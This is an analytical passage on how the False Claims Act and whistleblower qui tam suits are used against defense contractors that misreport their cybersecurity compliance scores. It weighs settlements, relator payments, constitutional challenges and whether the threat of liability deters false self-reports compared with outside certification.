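A contractor's suppliers, including small machine shops, can also be liable under the Act. Swiss Automation, a precision machining company in Illinois, made parts for larger defense contractors. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* describes allegations that it failed to protect drawings of those parts and so caused false claims to be submitted. The government also alleged that the company knew the security requirements applied to suppliers.

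Owners and advisers are harder to hold liable. The ILC Dover whistleblower also sued the private equity firm that had owned the company, its later buyer Ingersoll Rand, and a cybersecurity firm that had worked for it. The government took over only the claims against ILC Dover and its affiliate, in order to settle them. The whistleblower's side dropped the other claims, though they may have had merit. Gallant, by contrast, had allegedly taken part in the misconduct.

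### Settlements without precedent

A settlement binds only the parties that sign it. Most of these companies admitted no liability. ILC Dover's parent company, for example, settled without admitting liability and said it had already resolved the issues, according to Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. No judge decided whether ILC Dover's security failures had cost the government $6.5 million.

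Lawyers can use the pattern of paying about double to estimate the next settlement, but it does not bind a court. At trial, a contractor can still argue that the government lost nothing because the product worked, and the government can ask for three times the full contract price.

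## How whistleblower suits work and why insiders file them

Most of the cybersecurity settlements began with a lawsuit by someone who had worked for the contractor. On 11 November 2026, Arnold & Porter counted 11 such settlements out of 17. Johnson Controls settled two more whistleblowers' suits two days later, which would bring the count to 12 of 18. Under the Act, the person who files such a suit is called a relator. In a cybersecurity case, the relator usually knows something the Defense Department cannot learn from its score database, such as whether the company ever installed the antivirus software it claimed to have.

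### From a sealed complaint to a payment

The relator starts by filing a complaint in federal court under seal, so neither the public nor the contractor can see it. The relator also gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The seal lasts 60 days, but a court can extend it for good cause, and it often lasts for years. Meanwhile, the department investigates, and the relator has to keep quiet about the suit.

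An investigation can begin quickly. According to SecurityWeek, the law firm for the MORSECORP whistleblower said its client raised concerns in January 2023. The government subpoenaed the company that March. The case against Penn State moved more slowly. *DOJ Continues Crackdown on Cybersecurity Compliance with $1.25M FCA Settlement* (2024) reports that a chief information officer at the university's Applied Research Laboratory filed the suit, and that the parties asked the court for a long pause so the Justice Department could finish investigating. The settlement came two years after he sued.

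After investigating, the department can take over the case, called intervening, or decline it. If it intervenes, it has primary responsibility for the case and the relator has a secondary role. If it declines, the relator may continue alone on the government's behalf, as Brian Markus did against Aerojet. The department may also intervene in only part of a case or only to settle it.

The government can also ask the court to dismiss the suit over the relator's objection, even after declining to get involved. Willett (2026) applied this rule for the Fifth Circuit on 13 November in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. Brook Jackson had worked for about two weeks at a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and she alleged that Pfizer had given regulators fabricated or manipulated data. The government let her proceed alone but later moved to dismiss,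 arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with requests for evidence. The Fifth Circuit held that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in granting the motion.

An administration that considered the cybersecurity rules too costly could presumably use the same power against suits that enforce them. But the current administration has kept settling such suits since it suspended outside certification.

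If the case produces money, the relator receives 15% to 25% of it when the government intervened and 25% to 30% when it did not. The higher range compensates for the extra work and risk of pursuing the case alone. The defendant must also pay the relator's reasonable legal costs. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the violation, and a relator convicted of a crime for taking part in it gets nothing. These limits could matter in a cybersecurity case, because the employee who knows most about a false score may be the one who entered it.

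### Who can bring a suit

The first-to-file bar prevents any other private person from bringing a related suit based on the same underlying facts while the first relator's suit is pending. If two technicians at the machine shop both know that its laptops are unencrypted, the one who files second may get nothing. The rule spares the government from paying twice for the same information, but it also gives an insider a reason to sue quickly instead of spending a year trying to persuade the company to fix the problem. The two Johnson Controls suits may have concerned different facts, or the parties may have settled without asking a court which relator had priority.

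The public-disclosure bar has its origin in *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), in which the Supreme Court allowed a relator to recover from electrical contractors who had rigged bids, although the government said he had copied his allegations from its own criminal indictment. Congress restricted qui tam suits later that year. Today, a court must generally dismiss a suit if certain federal proceedings, federal reports or the news media have already disclosed substantially the same allegations. The suit can survive the bar if the government opposes dismissal or the relator qualifies as an "original source", for example by having independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public and giving it to the government before suing.

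A technician could probably still sue over the machine shop's score after a newspaper reported that hackers had stolen its drawings, because the article would not disclose that the shop had lied about its security. If the newspaper had also published the false score and the consultant's report that contradicted it, the technician would need to add important information to what the newspaper had published.

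Relators also have to describe a fraud in detail before they can demand the company's documents, which an outsider will find difficult. Skadden's *Seventh Circuit Outlines Potential Path to Dismissal of Outsiders’ Qui Tam Actions* (2026) describes a relator who alleged that companies had falsely certified their compliance to Medicare. The relator knew how the defendants dispensed drugs only from a written narcotics policy, and the court upheld the dismissal. An outsider to the machine shop would have even less evidence, because the shop's security plan and score are not public. A technician might have the plan, the score and the emails about both, but might never have seen an invoice.

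### The suit against ILC Dover

ILC Dover's former director of security filed the suit behind the $13 million settlement. According to Arnold & Porter, he alleged that he had raised concerns internally about ILC's failure to meet the security requirements and that the company did nothing to address his concerns. One of his allegations was that ILC used the standard version of Office 365 for email instead of the version for government contractors.

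According to Crowell & Moring, his complaint alleged that ILC Dover had "no organizational system" for identifying which contracts involved CUI or contained the security clauses, but also that he persuaded management to address this towards the end of 2023. This complicates the account above, though both allegations could be true if the company began sorting its contracts but left most of the gaps in its network open.

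The government's allegations suggest that ILC made slow progress. The government alleged that outside consultants found dozens of missing controls in November 2018 and again in September 2024. With those controls missing, ILC would have scored -59 and then 21 if it had had the security plans needed for a valid score. That is a substantial improvement of 80 points, but after almost six years the company would still have been 89 points short of full implementation. ILC Astrospace, the affiliate, allegedly posted no assessment between November 2020 and October 2024.

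The relator received $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. Steptoe reports that ILC also agreed to pay $288,000 for his attorney's fees and expenses, and another $180,000 to him to settle separate claims that the public agreement does not describe. Arnold & Porter thinks the $180,000 resolved his claim that he lost his job for raising concerns. That seems likely, because he had made such a claim against ILC and Ingersoll Rand, which later bought ILC.

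His side dropped his fraud claims against ILC's past and present owners and against the cybersecurity firm Gray Analytics, and no court decided whether those claims had merit. The claims that ILC settled also remain allegations.

Gray Analytics is accredited to carry out CMMC assessments. The Act also covers knowingly causing a false claim, so it could in principle apply to an assessor that approved a network it knew was deficient. An assessor that did careful work and missed a problem would not be liable. The relator's side dropped the claim, so the case did not test how courts would apply the Act to an assessor.

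### What relators receive and how long they wait

Raytheon's former director of engineering received $1,512,000, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. The department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* and *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* give the payments in those cases. The Honeywell figure comes from National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*, and the Justice Department published the amount for Swiss Automation, the Illinois machining company. The waits below run from filing to the settlement announcement. Most are approximate because they are based on the year in the court's case number.

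| Case | Relator's former job | Payment | Share of settlement | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | Senior director for cybersecurity | $2.61 million | 29% | 6 years 9 months |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | Director of engineering | $1,512,000 | 18% | 3 years 9 months |
| MORSECORP | Not stated | $851,000 | 18.5% | About 2 years |
| Honeywell Aerospace | IT employee | $375,823 | 18.4% | About 4 years |
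| Georgia Tech | Two members of the cybersecurity team | $201,250 between them | 23% | About 3 years |
| Swiss Automation | Quality-control manager | $65,291 | 15.5% | About 3 years |

Markus received the largest percentage because the government had declined his case. If it had intervened and his share had been 18% of the same $9 million, he would have received $1.62 million. He received about $1 million more for taking the case to trial without the government, at the risk of getting nothing.

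The size of the settlement affected relators' payments much more than their percentage did. Georgia Tech's relators had the second-highest percentage but one of the smallest payments, and they had to split it. Settlements depend partly on how much the contractor billed, so an employee who exposes severe security failings at a small supplier may receive far less than one who exposes moderate failings at a large one.

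Small payments to whistleblowers weaken the Act as a check on small contractors. The quality-control manager at Swiss Automation received the equivalent of about $20,000 for each year he waited. Whistleblower lawyers usually take a percentage of the relator's payment, often a third or more, so he may have kept less. An employee who expected to lose their job for reporting would need a motive besides that money. Lawyers paid only from a recovery also have little reason to take small cases, although the legal fees a losing defendant must pay help somewhat.

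The wait also delays the correction of false reports, because a contractor that does not know about a sealed suit has no new reason to fix its score. The government can reveal its interest with a subpoena, as it did with MORSECORP, but it may sometimes prefer to gather evidence first. Illumina's case was fairly quick by comparison, with the relator filing in September 2023, less than two years before the settlement, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Ends July 2025 with Two Groundbreaking FCA Settlements*.

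### Protection against retaliation

The Act protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation for lawful acts in support of a qui tam suit and for other efforts to stop a violation. An employee who wins a retaliation claim can get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The employee has three years to sue and can win even if no fraud case succeeds.

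To bring a retaliation claim, an employee must allege that they did something the Act protects, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer punished them for it. The employer's knowledge can be hard to establish because many employees complain about bad work without mentioning fraud. Jackson had repeatedly reported problems at the vaccine trial sites to her supervisors, and her employer fired her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. The trial judge nevertheless found that she had not adequately alleged protected conduct or her employer's knowledge of it. The Fifth Circuit agreed that she had no valid retaliation claim.

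Suppose a technician at the machine shop tells the owner that the laptops need encryption. The owner could reasonably take this as ordinary computer advice. The technician would have a much better retaliation case after telling the owner that the shop has falsely told the Army its laptops are encrypted and is still sending invoices, because the owner would then have notice of a possible false claim.

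The Honeywell relator alleged that the company's response to her warnings amounted to constructive discharge, in which an employer makes conditions so bad that a reasonable person would resign, according to National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities*. Her complaint concerned a "Gray Network" that the company used for quantum computing contracts. She alleged that the network's firewall was a "smokescreen" for poor security and that the company had failed to report suspected incidents. Honeywell did not admit her allegations.

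The legal protection compensates people after the damage is done, so it probably encourages fewer reports than its generous terms suggest. A security manager who wins double back pay may still struggle to find another job in a small industry. Listening to complaints is a cheaper way for companies to reduce the number of suits. A defence lawyer told Bloomberg Government that many contractors keep their compliance and security teams apart, so a security employee's concern never reaches anyone who would investigate it. Some of those employees may have gone to a lawyer mainly because nobody at the company answered them.

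### Whether rewards bring out fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees first brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The study also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health-care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often earn a reward under the Act. The gap suggests that rewards matter a great deal, but health care differs in other ways too. Many clerks and nurses can see a false medical bill, whereas only a few people in a finance department may understand a false balance sheet. Cybersecurity may be more like the balance sheet, because few employees can compare a contractor's reported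 score with its actual network.

In 82% of the cases in the same study where the employee who came forward could be identified, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. The sample includes only discovered frauds, so it cannot show what proportion of all frauds employees expose.

The economist Jetson Leder-Luis asked in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* whether successful suits change what other companies do. For several types of Medicare billing that whistleblowers had challenged, he estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits by comparing that billing with other kinds of medical care whose costs had previously followed a similar path. The suits recovered $1.9 billion, and he estimated that they reduced Medicare spending by nearly $19 billion.

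This is better evidence of deterrence than a count of settlements, because it measures behaviour outside the courtroom. But he chose large, successful suits, which were more likely than ordinary ones to change an industry's behaviour. Medicare also tightened some of its payment rules after the same scandals, so the effect of the suits is hard to separate from that of the new rules. The method also needs a figure that everyone can track, such as Medicare's spending on a treatment. The Defense Department's database of scores would not work, because a false score of 110 looks the same as a true one.

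Larger rewards can attract more cases and better ones. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied suits under the Act and found that stronger financial incentives were associated with more filings, a larger share of suits in which the government intervened, and a larger share in which the defendant settled. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted speculative suits, those shares should have fallen.

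### Weak and opportunistic suits

Most qui tam suits end without a settlement. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority* cites data from January 2009 to June 2020 in which the government intervened in about 25% of cases. Roughly 90% of those settled, compared with 10% of the cases that relators pursued alone. Out of 100 suits, about 22 would therefore settle with the government's involvement and at most 7 or 8 without it, leaving around 70 with no settlement.

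Those figures may make the government's judgment look better than it is. In some cases, including ILC Dover's, the government intervenes only once it has a settlement to sign, so the intervention could not have predicted the outcome. A defendant also has more reason to settle with the Justice Department than with a lone former employee. But a difference this large probably means that many of the declined suits were weak. Weak suits still cost defendants legal fees, and the department has to investigate every suit to find out which are weak.

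The number of suits is also growing. Mayer Brown reports a record 1,297 in fiscal 2025. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that relators had filed more than 780 in fiscal 2026 by April, which would put the year on course for another record. Few of the suits made public concern cybersecurity, although others may still be under seal.

Some relators have never worked for the companies they sue. The relator in *United States ex rel. CIMZNHCA v. UCB* (7th Cir. 2020) was a company that investors had formed to bring qui tam suits. It belonged to a group that had filed eleven similar suits against dozens of drug companies and related businesses. The government investigated, concluded that the claims lacked merit and asked the courts to dismiss them. The Seventh Circuit held that the government was entitled to a dismissal.

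This business model would be hard to apply to defence cybersecurity, because investors cannot look up a contractor's score or scan its internal network. Opportunism there is more likely to come from lawyers looking for insiders. A defence lawyer told Bloomberg Government that whistleblower attorneys apparently think cyber cases "may lead to a pot of gold". The head of The Anti-Fraud Coalition, an organisation that supports whistleblowers, agreed that lawyers look for the cases the government says it wants. Whistleblower firms have also advertised for cybersecurity clients on social media.

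Lawyers' advertising can attract false accusations as well as true ones, but the lawyers have a reason to tell them apart. One whistleblower firm said it had received over a hundred reports of cybersecurity failures since 2021. That is several times the number of cybersecurity settlements nationwide, so presumably most of the reports either never became suits or have yet to produce a result. Some were probably mistaken, and others may have been accurate but about contractors too small to be worth suing.

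### The constitutional challenge

Qui tam suits let a private person (the relator) enforce a public law, and several judges think the Constitution does not allow this. Article II gives the executive power to the president (the Vesting Clause), requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed (the Take Care Clause), and sets out how the government appoints its officers (the Appointments Clause). The president does not choose relators and cannot fire them. In a 2023 dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether the suits are constitutional, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have since expressed similar doubts.

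On 30 September 2024, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, became the first judge to strike down the modern qui tam provisions. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, a doctor had accused her employer of Medicare fraud, and the government had declined to join her suit. National Law Review's *The Battle Continues* explains that a person is an officer of the United States if he or she exercises significant authority under federal law and holds a continuing position established by law. Mizelle found that relators meet both conditions. Since nobody had properly appointed the doctor as an officer, she could not sue for the government.

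The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed this ruling on 1 September 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), the court held that a relator has no continuing position. The role ends with the case, pays a single reward for success instead of a salary, and cannot pass to a successor. The Supreme Court had treated an independent counsel, a type of special prosecutor, as an officer even though that role was also limited to one matter. But a successor could take over an independent counsel's prosecution, and the money came from a permanent government fund.

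Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Holds That Qui Tam Provisions Of The False Claims Act* notes that the Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected challenges to qui tam suits. The Supreme Court often waits until appeals courts disagree, so it is less likely to take up the question soon.

The Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it sent the case back for Judge Mizelle to consider the Vesting and Take Care Clauses. The test under those clauses is whether the president has enough control over people who enforce the law, whether or not they are officers. Mizelle could strike down the provisions again for a different reason, and the case could return to the Eleventh Circuit.

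The government's power to dismiss a suit is a good answer to this argument. Willett wrote in November that the claims "remain the Government's to control", and Jackson lost her claims because the government did not want them to continue. An opponent could reply that the government needs a court's permission to dismiss a suit, and that the relator makes the daily decisions until the government asks for it.

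The Justice Department still defends qui tam suits, but more narrowly than before. EnforceMintz's *Qui Tam Quandaries* compares the briefs the department filed in the Zafirov appeal in January and April 2025, before and after it responded to the change of administration. In the later brief, the department conceded that there would be "substantial questions" under the Take Care Clause if qui tam suits were a new development. It relied instead on the fact that Congress has authorized such suits since the country's earliest years.

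In the Third Circuit, the drug company Janssen is challenging a $1.64 billion judgment in *Penelow*, another case that the government declined to join. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that Judge Cindy Chung asked why the challengers wanted the court to strike down the provisions altogether rather than only where a relator proceeds alone. The court heard argument in March 2026 and then referred the case to a mediator. It had not ruled by early September, and a settlement could end the case without a ruling.

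The full Fifth Circuit upheld qui tam suits in 2001. Judge James Ho has urged the court in an opinion to reconsider that decision (Coffey, 2025, *Courts Renew Scrutiny Of The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions*). According to Morgan Lewis, another of the court's judges has made the same request in a separate opinion, and the court could reconsider the issue in a pending Texas appeal, *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*. A three-judge panel cannot overrule the 2001 decision, so the full court or the Supreme Court would have to.

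A ruling against every qui tam suit would still let the Justice Department bring its own cases, as it did against LOGZONE, but insiders would lose the right to sue and to receive a share of any money recovered. The narrower approach in Chung's question would affect far fewer cybersecurity cases. It would have stopped Markus from taking Aerojet to trial, but the suits against ILC Dover and Georgia Tech could still have settled as they did, because the government had taken over the claims it settled.

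## Whether the threat of liability makes self-reports accurate

A contractor that cares only about money will misreport its cybersecurity when the saving is larger than the cost of being caught times the chance of being caught. If a false report saves $100 and would cost $400 if discovered, misreporting is profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%. Settlements show the cost of being caught but not the chance of it, and deterrence depends equally on both.

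### What a false score saves

At the House hearing in November 2026, Lyndon Lattie said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for passing an outside assessment. According to MeriTalk, the quote covered preparation, the assessor's fee and any fixes needed to pass. Suppose the machine shop gets the same quote and could save the whole $200,000 by reporting a false score.

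If being caught would cost the shop $507,144, the amount LOGZONE paid, a false score is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above about 39%. If it would cost $13 million, the amount ILC Dover and its affiliate paid, a chance above about 1.5% is enough to deter the shop.

The LOGZONE figure is much more realistic for a small company. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) reports that LOGZONE had received $682,193.37 under its two Navy contracts, and that half of the settlement was restitution. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) notes that the restitution alone was more than a third of those payments, although LOGZONE was not selling cybersecurity. The settlement was harsh for a company with such small contracts, but not very large compared with the cost of securing a network. A company big enough to face a $13 million settlement would probably have more computers to secure.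 If securing them cost $2 million, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 15%, not 1.5%.

The $200,000 is also only a rough measure of the saving. It includes the assessor's fee, which the shop does not have to pay while outside certification is suspended. But the Small Business Administration's estimate for a small company that assesses itself was $388,600. With a saving that large, a settlement the size of LOGZONE's would deter the shop only if its chance of being caught were above 77%.

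### Costs that the settlement figures leave out

A contractor that is caught also has to pay its lawyers. If the shop spent $300,000 on them, its total cost would rise to about $807,000, and the chance of being caught needed to deter a false report would fall from 39% to 25%.

Delay weakens the threat. LOGZONE settled almost five years after it posted its score. To a company that can earn 8% a year on its money, paying $507,144 in five years costs only about $345,000 today, so the chance of having to pay must rise to 58% to deter a false score.

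The cost of lost contracts is harder to estimate. The government can bar a dishonest company from new contracts, which might close a shop that works only for the military. But an honest company can lose business too. If the Army would give the bracket contract to a competitor after seeing the shop's true score, a false score earns the shop the profit on that contract as well as the money it saves on security.

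The calculation also assumes that the owner cares only about money and knows the odds of being caught. Many owners would report honestly whatever the odds, and others may overestimate them after reading about a settlement. Better security also has some value to the shop, because it protects the payroll and the shop's own designs. The calculation can therefore identify companies that the threat of liability probably does not deter, but it can't predict how many of them will lie.

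### What government assessors found

The best evidence on contractors' security comes from DIBCAC, the Defense Department's assessment centre. According to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, its director, John Ellis, said in 2022 that three-quarters of the 220 contractors it had assessed over the previous three years had failed to implement baseline controls and had to agree to fix them. Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions* reports a similar result from about 300 assessments, with only 25% of companies fully meeting the 110 requirements. Yet Ellis said that many of the scores in the department's database were "very, very, very high", which worried him because officials were relying on them.

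This is good evidence that many contractors were not fully compliant, but much weaker evidence that they misreported their scores. A company that reported 85 and received 85 from DIBCAC would be among the 75% that fell short, even though its report was accurate. Measuring accuracy requires both the reported and assessed scores for each company. Both are public for a few companies, such as LOGZONE (110 reported, -170 assessed) and MORSECORP (104 reported, -142 assessed by a consultant), but mainly because their scores were bad enough to lead to a case.

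The requirements that companies most often failed also suggest that some of the shortfalls were moderate. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten most common failures. The first five are approved encryption, multifactor authentication, fixing system flaws, periodic risk assessment and scanning for vulnerabilities. The others include reviewing logs and testing the incident response plan. Under the department's scoring method, a company that completely failed all ten but met every other requirement would lose 36 of 110 points and score 74. Some of those gaps are serious, but the score is still far above LOGZONE's -170.

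DIBCAC's sample was not random either. The assessments it began in 2019 were voluntary, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*, and companies that volunteer are probably more confident than average. The Department of Defense has also said it may choose companies by how critical their programmes are, and companies on critical programmes may be larger and have better security staff. Both effects would make the true failure rate higher than 75%. But officials might also pick companies they already suspect, which would have the opposite effect. Ellis was willing to extrapolate his figure to the whole industry, but the evidence doesn't really support a specific number.

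### Audits and surveys

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General has examined fewer companies. Its *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits from 2018 to 2023, which covered 29 contractors. Four of the audits found contractors that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and four found contractors that were slow to identify or fix vulnerabilities. The auditors tested only selected requirements, and the summary counts the audits that found a weakness, not the contractors that had it, so it gives no failure rate comparable to DIBCAC's.

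For the largest of these audits, in 2019, the DoD Office of Inspector General started with 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million, chose 26 without random sampling, and assessed the security controls at nine. Findings from nine companies chosen this way can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

In all five audits, contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements the auditors tested. By October 2023, 24 of the auditors' recommendations about this oversight were still open, some after four years. A contractor at the time could reasonably expect the official managing its contract not to check its score.

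*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, examines how well the department had planned the CMMC programme. It is often relevant to the debate over certification, but GAO did not test contractors' scores, so the report does not show whether they are accurate.

Merrill Research surveyed 302 defense contractors in 2026 for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. According to MeriTalk, their average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier, but only 65% of those that had submitted a score were very or extremely confident that it was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

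The fall in confidence might be a sign of progress, because a company can be confident in a made-up score until it starts a proper assessment and finds reasons for doubt. An average of 51 also suggests that many contractors are willing to report serious gaps, since they would have posted 110 if they were all lying without fear. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the False Claims Act, because contractors were also preparing for outside assessors who would have exposed a false score.

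The survey results may be unreliable. In the 2025 survey, 30% of contractors said they had completed a medium or high assessment, the two kinds that government staff carry out (CyberSheath, 2025). If that were true of all 80,000 or so companies that hold CUI, the government would have assessed about 24,000 of them, but DIBCAC had done about 300 assessments by 2022. Either the sample was very unusual, or some respondents did not know what kind of assessment they had completed, which would be a reason to doubt their scores.

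### Few settlements and many contractors

According to GAO, about 200,000 companies supply the Defense Department. A department official estimated in 2021 that around 80,000 of them held CUI, README reports. About 20,000 had a score in the database in 2022.

The number of cases is tiny by comparison. In fiscal 2025, the busiest year so far, five of the settlements concerned defense contractors or universities that had to implement NIST SP 800-171: Penn State, MORSECORP, Raytheon, Aero Turbine and Georgia Tech. The government generally has six years to sue under the Act. If the Justice Department kept up that pace for six years, it would settle with 30 companies that misreported. If 300 had misreported, each would have a 10% chance of being caught. The table shows the largest number of companies that could be misreporting for the threat to still deter a company that would save $200,000 by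 misreporting.

| Cost if caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter | Most companies that could be misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| $507,144 (LOGZONE) | 39% | 76 |
| $2.7 million (the median of the 19 settlements since 2022) | 7.4% | 405 |
| $13 million (ILC Dover) | 1.5% | 1,950 |

The threat of liability deters a company like LOGZONE from misreporting only if no more than 76 of the 80,000 companies with CUI, or about one in a thousand, are misreporting. Even with a $13 million settlement, the limit is about one in forty. Nobody knows how many companies misreport, but if DIBCAC's results are roughly representative, tens of thousands have security gaps they could be tempted to hide.

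The calculation probably understates the chance somewhat, because some suits are still under seal and the government may discover a false score and demand repairs without bringing a case. The chance also varies a great deal between companies. A large contractor employs dozens of people who could compare its score with its network, and any of them could sue. The machine shop may have only one technician, perhaps a relative of the owner. Still, these figures would have to be very wrong for a small company's chance to be anywhere near 39%.

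### When liability works better than regulation

Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law, where a government can let victims sue after an accident or set safety rules beforehand. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four factors that determine which works better.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when a company understands the risks of its work better than a regulator does, because the company can choose the precautions that make sense for it. A regulator with poor information would ask too much of some companies and too little of others. The machine shop, unlike the Pentagon, knows which computers hold the Army's drawings, but it may need an outside assessor to tell it whether its encryption meets the standard. The Pentagon has also already chosen the precautions it wants, which are the 110 requirements. It doesn't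 know whether the shop has taken them, and the shop can exploit that to misreport.

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to be careful if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. A factory with $1 million in assets, for example, can lose only that much even if it causes a $50 million explosion. Contractor cybersecurity has the same problem, since a stolen drawing of a missile part could do far more damage than a five-person shop could pay for. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defense industry, according to GAO. Settlements under the Act also tend to be small when the contract is small, however valuable the information.

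The threat of liability is weak when victims can't tell who harmed them or when the harm appears years later. A thief who copies a contractor's drawing leaves the original in place, so neither the contractor nor the Army may notice. The False Claims Act partly solves this problem by punishing the false statement itself, so nobody has to prove a theft. But someone still has to discover that the statement was false, and usually only insiders can.

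Administrative cost favours liability over regulation, because a lawsuit costs money only when someone sues, while a regulator has to check every company, including the careful ones. This is essentially the Pentagon's argument for suspending outside certification.

For large contractors, these factors are fairly evenly balanced between liability and certification. These companies can pay a judgment, employ many potential whistleblowers, and generally understand their own networks. Small suppliers are the hardest group to deal with under either system. They are less able to pay and more likely to escape a suit, which are both strong reasons not to rely on liability, but the cost of checking them is a strong reason not to rely on certification.

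Shavell's theory is about preventing harm, but the Act's direct aim is narrower. If the machine shop accurately reports a score of -50, the Army's drawings are still badly protected. Army officials then have to decide whether to keep sending drawings, demand repairs or find another supplier, and an accurate report improves security only if they act on it.

### Using both together

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation can set a minimum that applies to everyone, including companies that expect to escape a suit or could not pay damages. Liability then gives companies that pose unusually large risks a reason to do more than the minimum.

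Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Their argument depends on a company's uncertainty about how careful a court will expect it to have been, and would apply even if every injured person sued and every company could pay.

In the 1987 working version of the paper, Kolstad and colleagues write the company's expected cost as

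C(x) + A(x)R(x)

where x is how much care the company takes, C(x) is what that care costs, A(x) is the harm to expect from accidents at that level of care, and R(x) is the chance that a court will find the care inadequate and make the company pay.

Suppose a company expects its activity to cause $130,000 of harm, and could reduce that to $100,000 by spending $20,000 on precautions. Society would be better off if it did, because $20,000 prevents $30,000 of harm. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a court would find the company careless if it doesn't spend the money, so it expects to pay $65,000 in damages.

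If the legal standard is very vague, the precautions may barely affect the court's decision. The chance of losing stays at 50%, the expected payment falls to $50,000, and the company saves only $15,000. That is less than the $20,000 the precautions cost, so it takes too little care. If the standard is clearer, the precautions might reduce the chance of losing to 30%. The expected payment then falls to $30,000, which saves the company $35,000, so it takes the precautions. It would spend up to $35,000 to prevent only $30,000 of harm, which is too much care.

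A safety rule can correct the first problem by requiring a minimum level of care. Kolstad and colleagues found that this minimum should be lower when companies also face liability, because liability gives them a reason to exceed it.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in the proof. The equation uses the average harm from all accidents, but a company pays only for those in which a court finds it liable, and the average harm in those cases might differ. They showed that the equation holds if one also assumes that courts award the expected harm instead of the actual harm, and that the probability of an accident does not depend on whatever makes the court's standard uncertain. This correction is small and doesn't change the general lesson.

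Contractors face plenty of this kind of uncertainty. Security requirements contain words such as "periodically" and "equivalent", and courts have barely begun to decide what counts as material or how to measure the government's loss. On this theory, the Pentagon could combine the Act with an outside check that is less demanding than an assessment of all 110 requirements. An assessor might verify multifactor authentication, encryption and vulnerability scanning at every company with CUI, and the Pentagon would rely on the Act to deter false statements about the rest.

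A light check is enough only if the threat of liability does much to keep self-reports accurate. According to the working paper, the minimum level of checking should rise to the full level when there is no chance of a court judgment. A small supplier with no likely whistleblower faces almost no chance of one, so the theory supports thorough outside checks of such companies more than it first appears to.

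Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that in some situations a company that complies with a safety standard should face lower penalties or none, because courts make mistakes and the fear of a mistaken judgment can put companies off useful work. If certification similarly reduced a contractor's exposure under the Act, the contractor might be more willing to pay for it. But the protection should not cover a contractor that deceived its assessor, or contractors could use certification to escape liability for false statements.

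### The case for liability alone

The best argument for relying on the Act is that outside certification is expensive, and honest companies pay as much as dishonest ones. According to GAO, the department estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. These estimates exclude the work of fixing a network, which is one reason Lattie's quote was higher. The department expected at the time that about 40,000 companies would need an outside assessor. At $100,000 each, near the top of the range, that would come to $4 billion every three years.

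Some companies would leave defense work rather than pay. GAO warns that the cost of assessment and certification may lead small businesses not to participate. If a machine shop with poor security makes the only brackets that fit a particular vehicle, its departure could hurt the Army more than its poor security does.

There may also be too few assessors. GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms in December 2025. Assessing 40,000 companies every three years would require each firm to complete about 145 assessments a year, or nearly three a week. The department told GAO that it could waive the requirement if problems arose, but frequent waivers would defeat the programme's purpose.

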